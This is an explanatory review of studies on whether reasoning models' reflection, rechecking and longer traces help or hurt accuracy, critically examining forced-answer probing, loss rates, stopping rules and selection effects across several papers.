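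Long and colleagues divide reflective steps into rechecks, which test a result the model has already stated, and rethinks, which change the approach to the problem. GPT-5 did most of the labeling and classed about 85% to 95% of rechecks as confirmatory. To check GPT-5's labels, a human expert labeled 1,000 reflective steps and found 54 rechecks that corrected an error, 428 that didn't and 518 rethinks. The share of useful reflections in this sample therefore depends on whether rethinks are counted.

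| Steps counted as useful | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecks that corrected an error | All 1,000 reflective steps | 5.4% |
| Rechecks that corrected an error | The 482 rechecks | 11.2% |
| Rechecks that corrected an error, and all rethinks | All 1,000 reflective steps | 57.2% |

The share in the last row is too high, because many changes of approach don't help. If annotators counted only the rethinks that helped, the share would be between 5.4% and 57.2%, a range that includes the figure from He and colleagues. All three rows include corrections of intermediate results, such as a wrong product in the middle of a calculation, which is one reason even the lowest share is above 2%.

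Reflection also seems to work better before the first solution is complete than afterward. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined how models handled errors in their own reasoning. Within the first solution, 67.1% of attempted corrections fixed the error. In later solutions within the same trace, 64.2% were fake corrections, where the model changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. In another 31.1%, the model denied the error or left it in place, which leaves less than 5% that fixed it.

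Selection probably explains part of this drop, because a model catches its easiest mistakes early and the ones that survive into later solutions are harder to find. Experiments that plant errors in a trace avoid this problem because the researchers choose where each error goes. The drop still helps to explain why studies of whole traces find more successful corrections than studies that begin at the first answer.

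Jiang and colleagues go further, describing the first solution as the best and later alternatives as potentially harmful. Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't support this as a general rule, since final answers were usually a little better than first ones. Later solutions can still do harm in individual traces.

The labels that Long and colleagues used don't show how often a recheck introduces a mistake. Their instructions to GPT-5 put a recheck in the same category whether it confirmed a correct result, missed a mistake or introduced a new one, so some of the rechecks classed as confirmatory may have made a correct result wrong.

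Long and colleagues measured the net effect of rechecks by suppressing them. Whenever a classifier detected the start of a recheck, a program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. The program left rethinks alone. Suppressing every detected recheck lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It also shortened traces by 11% to 13%. Rechecks therefore improved accuracy on balance, although most of them changed nothing.

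The researchers also tried suppressing only the rechecks that looked unnecessary. For each recheck, the program found the 30 most similar ones in a store of 10,000 labeled rechecks and suppressed the new one if more than 80% of those had corrected nothing. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B and fell by 0.9 points for the smaller model. Suppressing some rechecks that would have made correct results incorrect could explain the gains, but so could chance. QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on AIME 2024 and lost 2.9 on AIME 2025, and each competition has only 30 problems.

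Suppressing every detected recheck lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.4 points, while stopping the model at its first written answer lowered it by 3.8. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to rethinks, which only stopping early removes. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different runs and classifiers. If this difference holds, Qwen3-8B gains more after its first answer from trying another approach than from checking its existing one.

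## How often does a trace pass through the correct answer and end wrong?

Studies that force a model to answer partway through its trace find many more lost correct answers than studies that read only the answers it writes there. Caldarella and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 lost the right answer in 22.1% of its traces on GPQA science questions and in 33.3% on AIME 2025. InternS1, an open model they also tested on text alone, lost it in 20.3% and 33.3%, respectively.

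The answers written in a trace rarely vary enough to produce such rates. In Cheng and colleagues' traces, models stated an answer eight times on average but seldom gave two different ones. The two studies used different models and questions, but the gap between their results suggests that many answers lost under forcing were never written down. If so, it is unclear whether the model had reached them.

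### Counting from the first correct prefix

Caldarella and colleagues cut the trace after every line and force the model to answer from each prefix, the part of the trace before the cut. They also force an answer at the empty prefix, before the model has reasoned at all. To force an answer, they add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by an open box for the model to fill. A small second model then extracts the answer.

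The first correct prefix is the shortest one that yields the right answer. Any reasoning after it counts as verbose or harmful overthinking, depending on whether the trace ends right. Let zᵢ be 1 if the forced answer after line i is right and 0 if it is wrong, with z₀ for the empty prefix and z_N for the complete trace. Then

h = 1 if z_N = 0 and at least one earlier zᵢ = 1, and h = 0 otherwise

H = the average of h over all questions

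In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the forced answers were 53, 47 and 41. The correct answer is 47, so the z values are 0, 1 and 0. Because at least one z value is 1, h is also 1.

Most of the study is about models that reason about images. The table gives H for five of them on school science diagrams (AI2D), general questions about images (MMStar) and math problems with images (MathVista).

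| Model | AI2D | MMStar | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualMind-VLM | 3.9% | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| MM-Eureka | 5.0% | 7.6% | 9.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 6.0% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | 7.1% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| R1-VL | 7.8% | 12.3% | 14.2% |

The highest rate for an image model was 23.3%, for R1-VL on the harder mathematics benchmark MathVision.

These models write short traces, averaging from 4 lines (DualMind-VLM on AI2D) to 46 (R1-VL on MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark). Qwen3 averaged 126 lines on GPQA and 373 on AIME. Each line adds a forced answer, so a longer trace gives the model more chances to be right at least once. Some of the difference between 4% and 33% may therefore come from the number of forced answers, although harder questions also produce longer traces and more mistakes.

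### What the oracle gives credit for

Caldarella and colleagues calculate that stopping Qwen3 at its first correct prefix would raise its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7%. They conclude that models are limited by their inability to stop at the right time as well as by how well they reason.

The 91.7% is not separate evidence for this, because the accuracy of a rule that stops at the first correct prefix always equals the actual accuracy plus H. The rule gets credit for every trace that ended right, since the whole trace counts as a correct prefix, and for every trace that reached the right answer but ended wrong. Caldarella and colleagues call this rule an oracle because it needs the answer key, and they say that nobody could deploy it. It is also a poor guide to what a usable rule could achieve, since it gives credit for right answers that the model had no reason to prefer to its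 wrong ones.

Some of those answers could be right by luck, even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. One random guess is right 0.1% of the time, but 373 independent guesses would include the right answer about 31% of the time. Qwen3 failed on 41.7% of its AIME traces. If 31% of those failed traces included the right answer by chance, they would account for about 13 of the 33 percentage points of loss.

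Real forced answers are neither independent nor blind. On GPQA, 126 independent guesses among four options would almost always include the right one, so the oracle would score close to 100%. The oracle scored 77.9% for Qwen3, so the forced answers must repeat each other a great deal. On AIME, the first right answer came about 30 lines into the trace on average. If all the lost answers had come from blind guesses, those answers would have been spread over the whole trace and pushed the average past line 60.

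An early right answer can be a good guess, a remembered answer or the result of a short solution. At the empty prefix, before any reasoning, Qwen3 answered 25.0% of AIME questions correctly, 250 times the rate of blind guessing. It may have worked these answers out internally, or its training data may have contained the problems. Either way, at least 8.3 points of the 33.3% loss must come from right answers that first appeared after some reasoning, because only 25.0% of answers were right before it. On GPQA, the entire 22.1% loss could come from answers that were right before any reasoning, because 37.0% of Qwen3's immediate answers were right. Blind guessing alone would get 25% right.

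On some image benchmarks, reasoning hardly changed accuracy. ThinkLite-VL scored 75.7% on the multiple-choice benchmark VMCBench without reasoning and 75.1% with it, so reasoning must have fixed about as many immediate answers as it broke. An oracle that picks the better of the immediate and final answers scored 84.3%, but having two attempts at each question would raise the score even if neither attempt were more reliable than the other.

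The AIME sample may also be very small. A score of 58.3% on 30 problems would mean about 17.5 right answers, so it can't come from one trace per problem. Qwen3's AIME percentages are all multiples of 1/12, and InternS1's are all multiples of 1/18. These could come from two passes over the 30 problems for Qwen3 and three for InternS1, but they could also come from only 12 traces and 18 traces. With 12 traces, Qwen3's 33.3% would be four lost answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

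### Free-form questions and the number of readings

Caldarella and colleagues answer the objection about luck by noting that models lost a larger share of the right answers they had reached on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones. Their text-only results show the same pattern. Among Qwen3 traces that reached the right answer at some point, 28% ended wrong on the multiple-choice GPQA and 36% on the free-form AIME. For InternS1, the figures were 24% and 46%.

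However, using this comparison as evidence against blind guessing assumes the same number of readings in each format. AIME traces had about three times as many lines as GPQA traces, so the model had about three times as many chances to reach the right answer and to leave it. AIME is also harder for these models to answer without reasoning. Its free-form answers are harder to score, so a correct final answer in an unexpected form could be counted as lost.

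The researchers also checked whether details of the procedure affected their results by running VL-Rethinker on MathVision with three random seeds, two wordings of the forcing sentence and two extracting models. Ranking the questions by the position of the first correct prefix gave much the same order each time, though changing the wording made the most difference. This shows that the model reliably gives a right answer earlier on some questions than on others. That would also happen if some questions were easier to guess, so the check doesn't distinguish lucky answers from ones the model worked out.

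Forcing the same number of answers in every trace would remove the advantage of long traces.

### Losses from the answer before reasoning

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond and the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. They divided every trace into tenths and took the most probable option letter at each cut as the forced answer.

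Their loss rate compares only two of these readings, the answer before any reasoning and the answer after the complete trace. It was 7% to 11% on GPQA Diamond and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro, depending on the model. The measure is narrower than H because it misses correct answers that appeared midway and then disappeared. Repairs outnumbered these losses by more than two to one on GPQA Diamond and more than four to one on MMLU-Pro, but they include gains from all of the reasoning, not only from reflection.

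Ballon and colleagues suggest that long reasoning occasionally leads models to wrong answers on harder questions, which would explain the higher rate on GPQA Diamond. The number of options could also explain it, because a model that guesses among four options will land on the correct answer by chance, and can then abandon it, more often than one that guesses among ten.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond gives a rough estimate of how many correct-to-incorrect flips could come from lucky first guesses. The model's immediate answers were wrong 69.2% of the time. Blind guessing among four options gives one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the model would have guessed right on about 23% of questions and known the answer to about 8%. If it keeps the answers it knows and reasons equally well on the other questions, whether or not its first guess was right, it must solve about 51% of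 those others to reach its final accuracy of 54.4%. It would then end wrong on about 49% of its lucky guesses, or 11% of all questions.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, accuracy before and after reasoning | Loss expected from luck | MMLU-Pro, accuracy before and after reasoning | Loss expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8% → 54.4% | 11% | 40.4% → 69.7% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8% → 49.0% | 13% | 43.1% → 61.1% | 4% |
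| Qwen3-14B | 38.4% → 62.5% | 9% | 50.4% → 76.6% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6% → 65.7% | 9% | 42.5% → 74.6% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3% → 73.1% | 7% | 46.4% → 79.4% | 2% |

Lucky guesses could therefore account for all the loss on GPQA Diamond and perhaps half or more of it on MMLU-Pro. This estimate is crude, because a model that can rule out one or two options isn't guessing at random. But it makes the 7% to 11% figure weak evidence that reasoning led the model to abandon correct answers it hadn't simply guessed.

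Formatting failures in the final reading can also look like losses, and they probably explain some of Qwen3-8B's. Its accuracy, unlike the other models', fell between the cut at 90% of the trace and the end. In about 27% of its complete traces, it began formatting a boxed answer where the researchers expected a single letter. The most probable letter was then usually A, whatever the question. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 33.6% for the traces with this fault and 71.6% for the others.

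Answers forced from unfinished traces also change late. In the last tenth of the trace, gpt-oss-120b switched its answer on 30% of GPQA Diamond questions and Qwen3-14B on 12%. Accuracy also rose fastest toward the end. Especially for the gpt-oss models, an answer forced mid-trace is often provisional, and a correct one may be just as tentative as the incorrect one that replaces it.

### Losses that recur on a rerun

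In an informal experiment with Google's Gemma 4 12B, the experimenter used the same cuts but counted a loss whenever the answer was right at any of them and wrong at the end. Of 1,198 questions, 179 (14.9%) were losses. The rate was 12.2% on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and 28.8% on GPQA Diamond. Of the 179 losses, 52 (4.3% of all questions) also met a stricter criterion.

These rates are higher than those of Ballon and colleagues partly because the definition is wider, though the model was also different. Even so, only ten evenly spaced cuts on GPQA Diamond gave a higher loss rate than the 22.1% found for Qwen3 on GPQA with a cut after every line.

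The experimenter proposed that models sometimes enter a state of "fragile correctness", in which they favor the right answer but are likely to abandon it if they keep reasoning. To test this, the experimenter took the questions on which the model had reached the right answer and then lost it, and reran them from the beginning. The model lost the right answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on questions it had answered correctly the first time or had got wrong throughout.

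That result shows that losses cluster on certain questions, but guessing would produce the same pattern. A model that can't solve a four-option question and makes four independent random guesses, the last being its final answer, will pass through the right answer and end wrong 43% of the time. The experimenter acknowledged this problem. About a quarter of the reruns lost an answer that had held more than 90% of the probability, and blind guessing is less likely to explain those. Even then, the model may not have solved the question, since models can be very confident in wrong answers.

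Rerunning the whole question also starts a new trace, so it doesn't test the point at which the model held the right answer. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares continuing from a partial trace with starting over, using the same problem and total number of tokens for both.

### What goes wrong after the right answer

Caldarella and colleagues examined the text after the last right answer in 4,842 traces from the image models. This text might contain no particular mistake if lost answers were only a matter of chance readings. For each trace, the researchers gave a judge model the last prefix with a right forced answer, the complete trace, the correct answer and usually the image. The judge classified the main error in the reasoning after that prefix as a visual error, a logical error or a miscalculation.

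Calculation errors were not the most common type for any combination of model and benchmark. They made up 0% to 21% of errors, and often less than 10%. Visual errors, such as misread labels or invented objects, were the most common type for most models on MMStar and reached 73.8% for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision. Logical errors were more common on MathVerse, where they reached 70.9% for R1-VL.

One of the logical errors comes from a question about a food web. The model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It then changed its answer to herring without giving a reason, even though by its own explanation herring would increase. In another case, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread part of the picture and got five, though its arithmetic was correct.

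The logical category is very broad, covering contradictions, irrelevant detours, choosing an option that doesn't match the reasoning, and any revision without new evidence. The judge also had to choose one of the three types even in unclear cases, and had no category for a correct guess. If a model guessed correctly at line 3 and then reasoned its way to a wrong answer, the judge would still attribute the error to the later reasoning. The low share of calculation errors is more informative because miscalculations are easier to recognize. It suggests that checking the arithmetic would prevent few of these losses, at least in models that work with images.

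### Stopping before the answer is lost

If extra reasoning causes losses, shorter traces might have fewer. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that stops the trace once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of lines. The rule needs no answer key.

| Stop after | Accuracy | Lines per trace | Lost answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finishes by itself | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| 5 unchanged lines | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
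| 2 unchanged lines | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

They conclude that early stopping removes wasted text without making the model more likely to keep a right answer. But the reported rise in losses is hard to accept as it stands. Adding the percentage of lost answers to the accuracy gives the share of traces that held the right answer at some point, which is 76.6% for complete traces and 82.7% with the five-line rule. A shortened trace contains only some of the forced answers in the complete one, so it can't hold the right answer more often. The two rows must come from different traces or count losses differently.

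Stopping after two unchanged lines lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, so the reasoning that the rule removed helped more often than it hurt. An early wrong answer can stay unchanged for two lines as easily as a right one.

Caldarella and colleagues also compared DualMind-VLM, which learned to choose between answering at once and reasoning, with VL-Rethinker, which learned to reflect. Their accuracy was almost equal (66.3% and 66.6%), but DualMind-VLM wrote half as many lines and lost 8.6% of answers instead of 11.1%. The researchers stress that many losses remained. Still, the rate was more than a fifth lower, so shorter reasoning may help, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

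About 87% of the traces that ever held the right answer ended with it. The paper's chart of what happens after the first correct prefix looks like much stronger evidence for stopping, because the probability that the answer is still right falls to about 20% after roughly 100 further lines. But the average trace had only 17 lines, so only unusually long traces can contribute to that part of the chart, and models tend to write those when they are struggling.

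Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) show in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* how misleading that selection can be. They stopped models at fixed token limits and kept the answers of any traces that had already finished. At 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA Diamond were still running. As the limit grew, accuracy over all questions improved, but accuracy among the traces still running stayed flat or fluctuated.

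On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 76.6% with 8,192, and 76.8% when allowed to finish. Smaller models' accuracy dipped slightly a few times late in the trace but generally rose. A single limit for every question therefore keeps a few correct answers from being lost but stops many wrong ones from being corrected. To do better, a stopping rule has to detect which traces currently have the right answer.

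The model's confidence is only of limited help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose over the course of the trace for both. Early on, it was 5 to 15 points higher for right answers on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro, but for most models this gap almost vanished by the end. Carlon and colleagues likewise found that models often assigned most of the probability to wrong early answers.

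Stopping a model while its current answer is wrong prevents it from correcting that answer. Ballon and colleagues took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave them to a second model, which either answered at once or continued reasoning. With Qwen3-8B's traces on GPQA Diamond, the smaller Qwen3-4B was right 22.3% of the time when it answered at once and 40.3% when it continued. For the larger gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 29.6% and 58.2%. These tests began only with wrong answers, so they couldn't measure how often further reasoning turns a correct answer wrong, but they show how many corrections a badly timed stop would prevent.

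The Gemma experimenter trained probes on the model's internal activations to predict when it was about to lose a right answer, and stopped the trace when a probe predicted a loss. The training data had 13,500 examples, from nine cuts in each of 1,500 runs, but only 8% of them preceded a loss. The best probe raised accuracy by 5.2% on questions chosen because the model had lost the answer, and by 8.3% on those that met the stricter criterion. The model had lost the answer on only 14.9% of all questions, so a gain of 5.2% on those would add less than one percentage point overall, even if the probe never stopped a trace that was about to correct a wrong answer.

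## How much of the loss does further thinking cause?

To measure how much further thinking lowers accuracy, researchers have to compare the answer a model would give at one point in a trace with the answers it reaches by continuing from that point. Counting lost answers isn't enough, because the model may have guessed a right answer that it would drop in most continuations, or lost one that it would usually keep. Zhou, Rong and Lin made the comparison for a small model on mathematics problems. When the model already had a right answer, continuing lowered its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average.

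### The answer now and the answer at the end

Zhou, Rong and Lin define two probabilities at each point of a trace. The commitment, π, is the chance that the model would be right if it stopped and answered now. The verdict, Φ, is the chance that its final answer will be right if it keeps reasoning. Stopping improves accuracy when π is larger than Φ and reduces it when π is smaller.

Their example has two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping now raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by the same amount in the second. Someone who knew only that each trace had a 50% chance of ending right couldn't tell which one to stop.

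This is a problem for stopping rules based on probes that predict whether a trace will end right, because such probes estimate only Φ. Tracking the prediction over time doesn't help. If an accurate forecast were expected to average 40% after the next paragraph, it would already be 40%. An exact forecast is therefore a martingale, which means it stays level on average, even when further reasoning is sure to do harm.

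Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, tracked something close to Φ by measuring how often models succeeded when continuing from successive prefixes of traces on AIME 2025. The success rate generally rose along traces that ended in a correct answer, but stayed low and fluctuated along traces that ended in an incorrect one. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered the rate and sometimes raised it sharply. Part of the rise comes from how the traces were selected, because a trace chosen for its correct answer must finish at 100%. A drop during self-correction means that the model became less likely to succeed, but it may not have had a correct answer before the drop.

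The difference between the two probabilities does measure harm. Let bₛ be the expected change in the commitment at step s, and let E stand for the average over the ways the trace could continue. Then

πₜ − Φₜ = −E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + … up to the last step]

In words, the chance that the current answer is right, minus the chance that the final answer is right, equals the net loss expected in between. The equation holds because the current answer becomes the final answer when the trace ends. Suppose π is 75%, and accuracy is expected to rise 5 points in the next paragraph and fall 30 points after that. Then Φ is 50%, and stopping now gains 25 points over continuing to the end. Stopping one paragraph later would gain 30, so one more paragraph can help even when continuing to the end does harm.

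### Continuing from 379 right answers

To estimate the two probabilities, Zhou, Rong and Lin used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They took every MATH-500 trace that gave a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended, and cut it at the first such answer. This produced 379 cuts. The model then wrote four new continuations from each cut, with the same overall limit of 4,096 tokens as before.

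The answer was right at every cut, and 96.4% of these continuations ended with the right answer, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 cuts. Exactly one ended with a wrong answer at 18 cuts, and at least two did at the other 13, including three cuts where all four did.

Twelve of the 379 cuts (3%) came from traces that had originally ended wrong. New continuations from those twelve ended right only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the others, and they account for nearly half of the losses. A study of failed traces alone would therefore have found that continuing loses the right answer about half the time.

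Even among the twelve, some traces had lost the right answer by chance. In a separate test with eight continuations from each cut, two of the twelve kept the right answer every time and two lost it every time. In 85 of the 96 continuations, the model reached the token limit before it finished, so the researchers forced a final answer. With more tokens, the model might have recovered some of the lost answers.

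The researchers sampled 16 immediate answers at each of these twelve cuts, which helps to distinguish answers the model gives reliably from ones it got right by luck. On one problem, all 16 were right but only one of eight continuations ended right, so further reasoning did make the model lose an answer it could give reliably.

The 3.6-point figure probably overstates the harm slightly, because some of the right answers at the cuts were lucky. The researchers selected cuts where the most probable answer was right and counted answering there as 100% accurate. If they had sampled answers instead, accuracy at the cuts would sometimes have been lower, and so would the loss from continuing.

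Losses also cluster on particular problems. The 3.4% rate comes from eight runs on each of 367 problems, with 100 lost answers in 2,936 traces. If every problem had the same rate, those losses would fall on about 89 problems, but they fell on 57. Ten problems accounted for 40% of the losses. On five problems, the model lost the right answer in at least five of eight runs, which would almost never happen if all problems had the same rate. Losses clustered similarly in the Gemma experiment, which used multiple-choice questions, but the answers here are free-form, so guessing is a less likely cause. The clustering also remains among problems on which the model gave an early right answer at least once.

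### A planted wrong answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to make the model abandon its right answers. At 90 of the cuts, they inserted "Wait, I made an error earlier" and a claim that the correct answer was some other value. This value was usually a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem in another run, and otherwise the right answer plus one. In a milder version at 96 cuts, they inserted a claim that there was a mistake but didn't include a different answer.

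| Inserted text | Forced answer right immediately afterward | Continuations that ended right | Continuations from the same cuts without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of an unnamed mistake | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Claim that a wrong value is correct | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |

After the specific claim, 64.4% of forced answers repeated the planted value, but only 5.0% of continuations ended with it. Final accuracy was 0.8 points lower than without the claim, a difference that could be due to chance. Further thinking removed nearly all of the errors that would have remained if the model had stopped right after the claim.

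A wrong forced answer after a right one may therefore just repeat the latest statement in the trace, and it doesn't mean that the model will end with a wrong answer. Such repetition probably also explains many short flips in ordinary traces. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model's original runs on the 367 problems, 10.9% of traces had at least one right-to-wrong change between forced answers, but most of those traces ended with the right answer.

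The planted claim included no argument for the wrong value, so nothing in it would lead a model that reworked the problem to that value. A mistaken argument may be harder for a model to correct when the model developed it itself.

### Accuracy can fall while answers improve

Many reports that reasoning can hurt accuracy rely on plots of accuracy against reasoning length. These plots can slope downward even if no answer gets worse, because models tend to finish easy problems early and spend longer on hard ones.

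Suppose a model works on six easy problems and four hard ones. After 1,000 tokens all ten traces are still running, and the forced answers are right on the six easy problems and one hard one, for an accuracy of 70%. By 2,000 tokens the model has finished the easy problems correctly, and its forced answers are right on two of the four hard ones. Accuracy among unfinished traces has fallen from 70% to 50%, although one answer improved and none got worse. Accuracy over all ten problems has risen from 70% to 80%.

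Zhou, Rong and Lin split such a change into two parts. For the traces that are still running at the later point,

change in the curve = (their later accuracy − their earlier accuracy) + (their earlier accuracy − the earlier accuracy of all traces then running)

The first part compares the same traces at two times, so it measures how their accuracy changed with further reasoning. The second part measures the effect of other traces finishing. In the example, accuracy on the four hard problems rose from 25% to 50%, so the first part is +25 points. Their earlier accuracy was 45 points below the 70% for all ten traces, so the second part is −45 points. Together, the two parts give the 20-point fall in the curve.

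The table gives results in percentage points for six models on the harder levels of MATH-500. The researchers added up the changes over four 512-token intervals, from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in the curve | Change in the same traces' answers | Effect of other traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
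| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The curve fell for five of the six models, although the answers in the traces still running improved for all six. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where answers within traces improved by 7.3 points while the curve fell by 4.4.

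This is strong evidence that a falling curve doesn't prove harm, at least for these models. The evidence is weaker for very long traces. When the researchers raised the token limit to 16,384, the curve fell by 28.6 points after the first 4,096 tokens. The estimated change within traces was a gain of 7.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to +21.8. The gains are also net figures, so some traces could have lost right answers while more corrected wrong ones.

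Some of the gain within traces may come from how researchers extract the answers. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) argues that forcing an answer interrupts a calculation in progress, so a model can fail to state an answer it would reach if it continued. This problem shrinks as a trace nears its end, so forced answers would become more accurate with length partly because they more closely match what the model would eventually answer.

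The answers given at the end of each trace also showed a selection effect. When Zhou, Rong and Lin sorted the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces by total length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for each additional 512 tokens. Among traces that the model finished on its own, it fell by only 2.4 points. Most of the steeper decline came from traces that hit the token limit before the model had committed to an answer. The benchmark's difficulty ratings explained only about 8% of the decline, so correcting only for those ratings would leave most of the selection effect in place.

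### What perfect stopping would gain

If further thinking rarely turns a right answer wrong, even a perfect stopping rule can't add much accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated the gain from an oracle that stops each trace at a right forced answer if there is one. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter one, and saved 39% of the tokens.

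Each of these gains comes from just two lost answers that the oracle could save, out of 110 traces for the smaller model (1.8%) and 80 for the larger one (2.5%). The intervals run from 0 to 4.5 points and from 0 to 6.2 points, respectively, so the true gains could be a few points higher.

None of the usable stopping rules in the study raised accuracy while saving tokens. The study replayed 44 versions on the smaller model's traces, including fixed limits, votes among forced answers and rules that stop when the answer stays the same. Stopping when two forced answers in a row agreed cut the average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. The study's own alarm, meant to predict when the commitment was eroding, lowered accuracy to 74.5% and caught neither of the two lost answers. The replay could stop traces only every 512 tokens, so rules designed to act after each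 sentence might do better with more frequent checkpoints.

*VERS* (2026) tested how continuing to reason after an answer settles affects a model's accuracy. The answer typically settled after about 540 tokens. When the model continued normally, it wrote another 2,388 tokens on average and reached 53.2% accuracy. When the researchers stopped the reasoning once the answer settled and had the model answer, accuracy was 3.9 points lower, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.3.

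Continuing to reason helped in this test because some of the settled answers were wrong, and stopping the reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on those questions. In the test with 379 cuts, every answer was right at the start, so continuing could only preserve the right answer or change it to a wrong one.

Much of the later text was still unnecessary. With the steering method from *VERS*, the model wrote about 75% fewer tokens after its answer had settled, and accuracy changed by −0.3 points (interval −3.2 to +2.7).

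### Reports that more thinking lowers accuracy

Several studies nevertheless report harm from long reasoning. In *Stop Spinning Wheels*, Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025) say that more reasoning adds little and may introduce errors after a completion point, which usually comes at the end of the first full solution. But they also report that accuracy stays high and roughly level after that point. Their stopping rule saved more than 30% of the tokens with equal or slightly higher accuracy. This is stronger evidence that models waste tokens than that they abandon correct answers.

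In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Shu Zhou and colleagues report an actual decline in accuracy. They tested DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They made each model reason for a set number of tokens, adding "Wait" if it started to finish early and forcing an answer at the limit. They scored all 60 problems at every length, so the decline can't come from easy problems finishing early.

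| Reasoning tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

The 0.9-point drop on AIME is hard to interpret. The researchers describe generating one deterministic answer per problem at each length. With 60 problems, accuracy could then change only in steps of about 1.7 points, so a 0.9-point drop would be about half a problem. Either they averaged over more runs than they describe or the figures contain an error.

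Their flip counts have a more serious problem. For each length, they say they counted all flips from that length up to 16,000 tokens. A count that starts later covers fewer steps, so it can't be larger. But their count of right-to-wrong flips rises from 31 when it starts at 1,000 tokens to 79 when it starts at 12,000. They list only 24 wrong-to-right flips from 12,000 tokens onward. With 60 problems, those 55 extra right-to-wrong flips would lower accuracy by about 92 points, but it fell by less than one.

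They conclude that losses start to outnumber repairs at around 7,000 tokens. Their accuracy figures contradict this too, because DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy rose 2 points between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, and accuracy on a fixed set of problems can rise only if repairs outnumber losses.

The researchers' reading of individual traces is more useful. In 54 of 80 right-to-wrong flips, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it reached the correct answer, 220, then decided it had overcounted and changed the answer to 198. In 16 other flips, it tried another method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10, the text became repetitive or unfocused. These cases show that models can reason their way out of right answers, but not how often they do so unprompted. In some of them, the model may have continued only because the researchers had added "Wait".

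Shu Zhou and colleagues tried to answer this objection with traces that the model had ended on its own. Accuracy was 71.9% for traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. Unlike their main experiment, this comparison has selection bias, because it compares different problems and, as the researchers note, the model probably writes more when it is uncertain.

The best amount of forced reasoning also depended on difficulty, ranging on MATH-500 from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest. A model forced to continue long after solving an easy problem may do worse, but in ordinary use it would usually have stopped by then.

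### Scores at maximum effort

Anthropic's recent models have an effort setting that controls how much work they do before answering, and the highest setting doesn't always score best. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of the company's own document, gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. The score rose from 43.0% at low effort to 55.4% at "xhigh", the second-highest setting, then fell to 54.7% at the maximum. With about 2,500 questions, each score has a sampling error of about one point, so chance alone could produce the 0.7-point drop.

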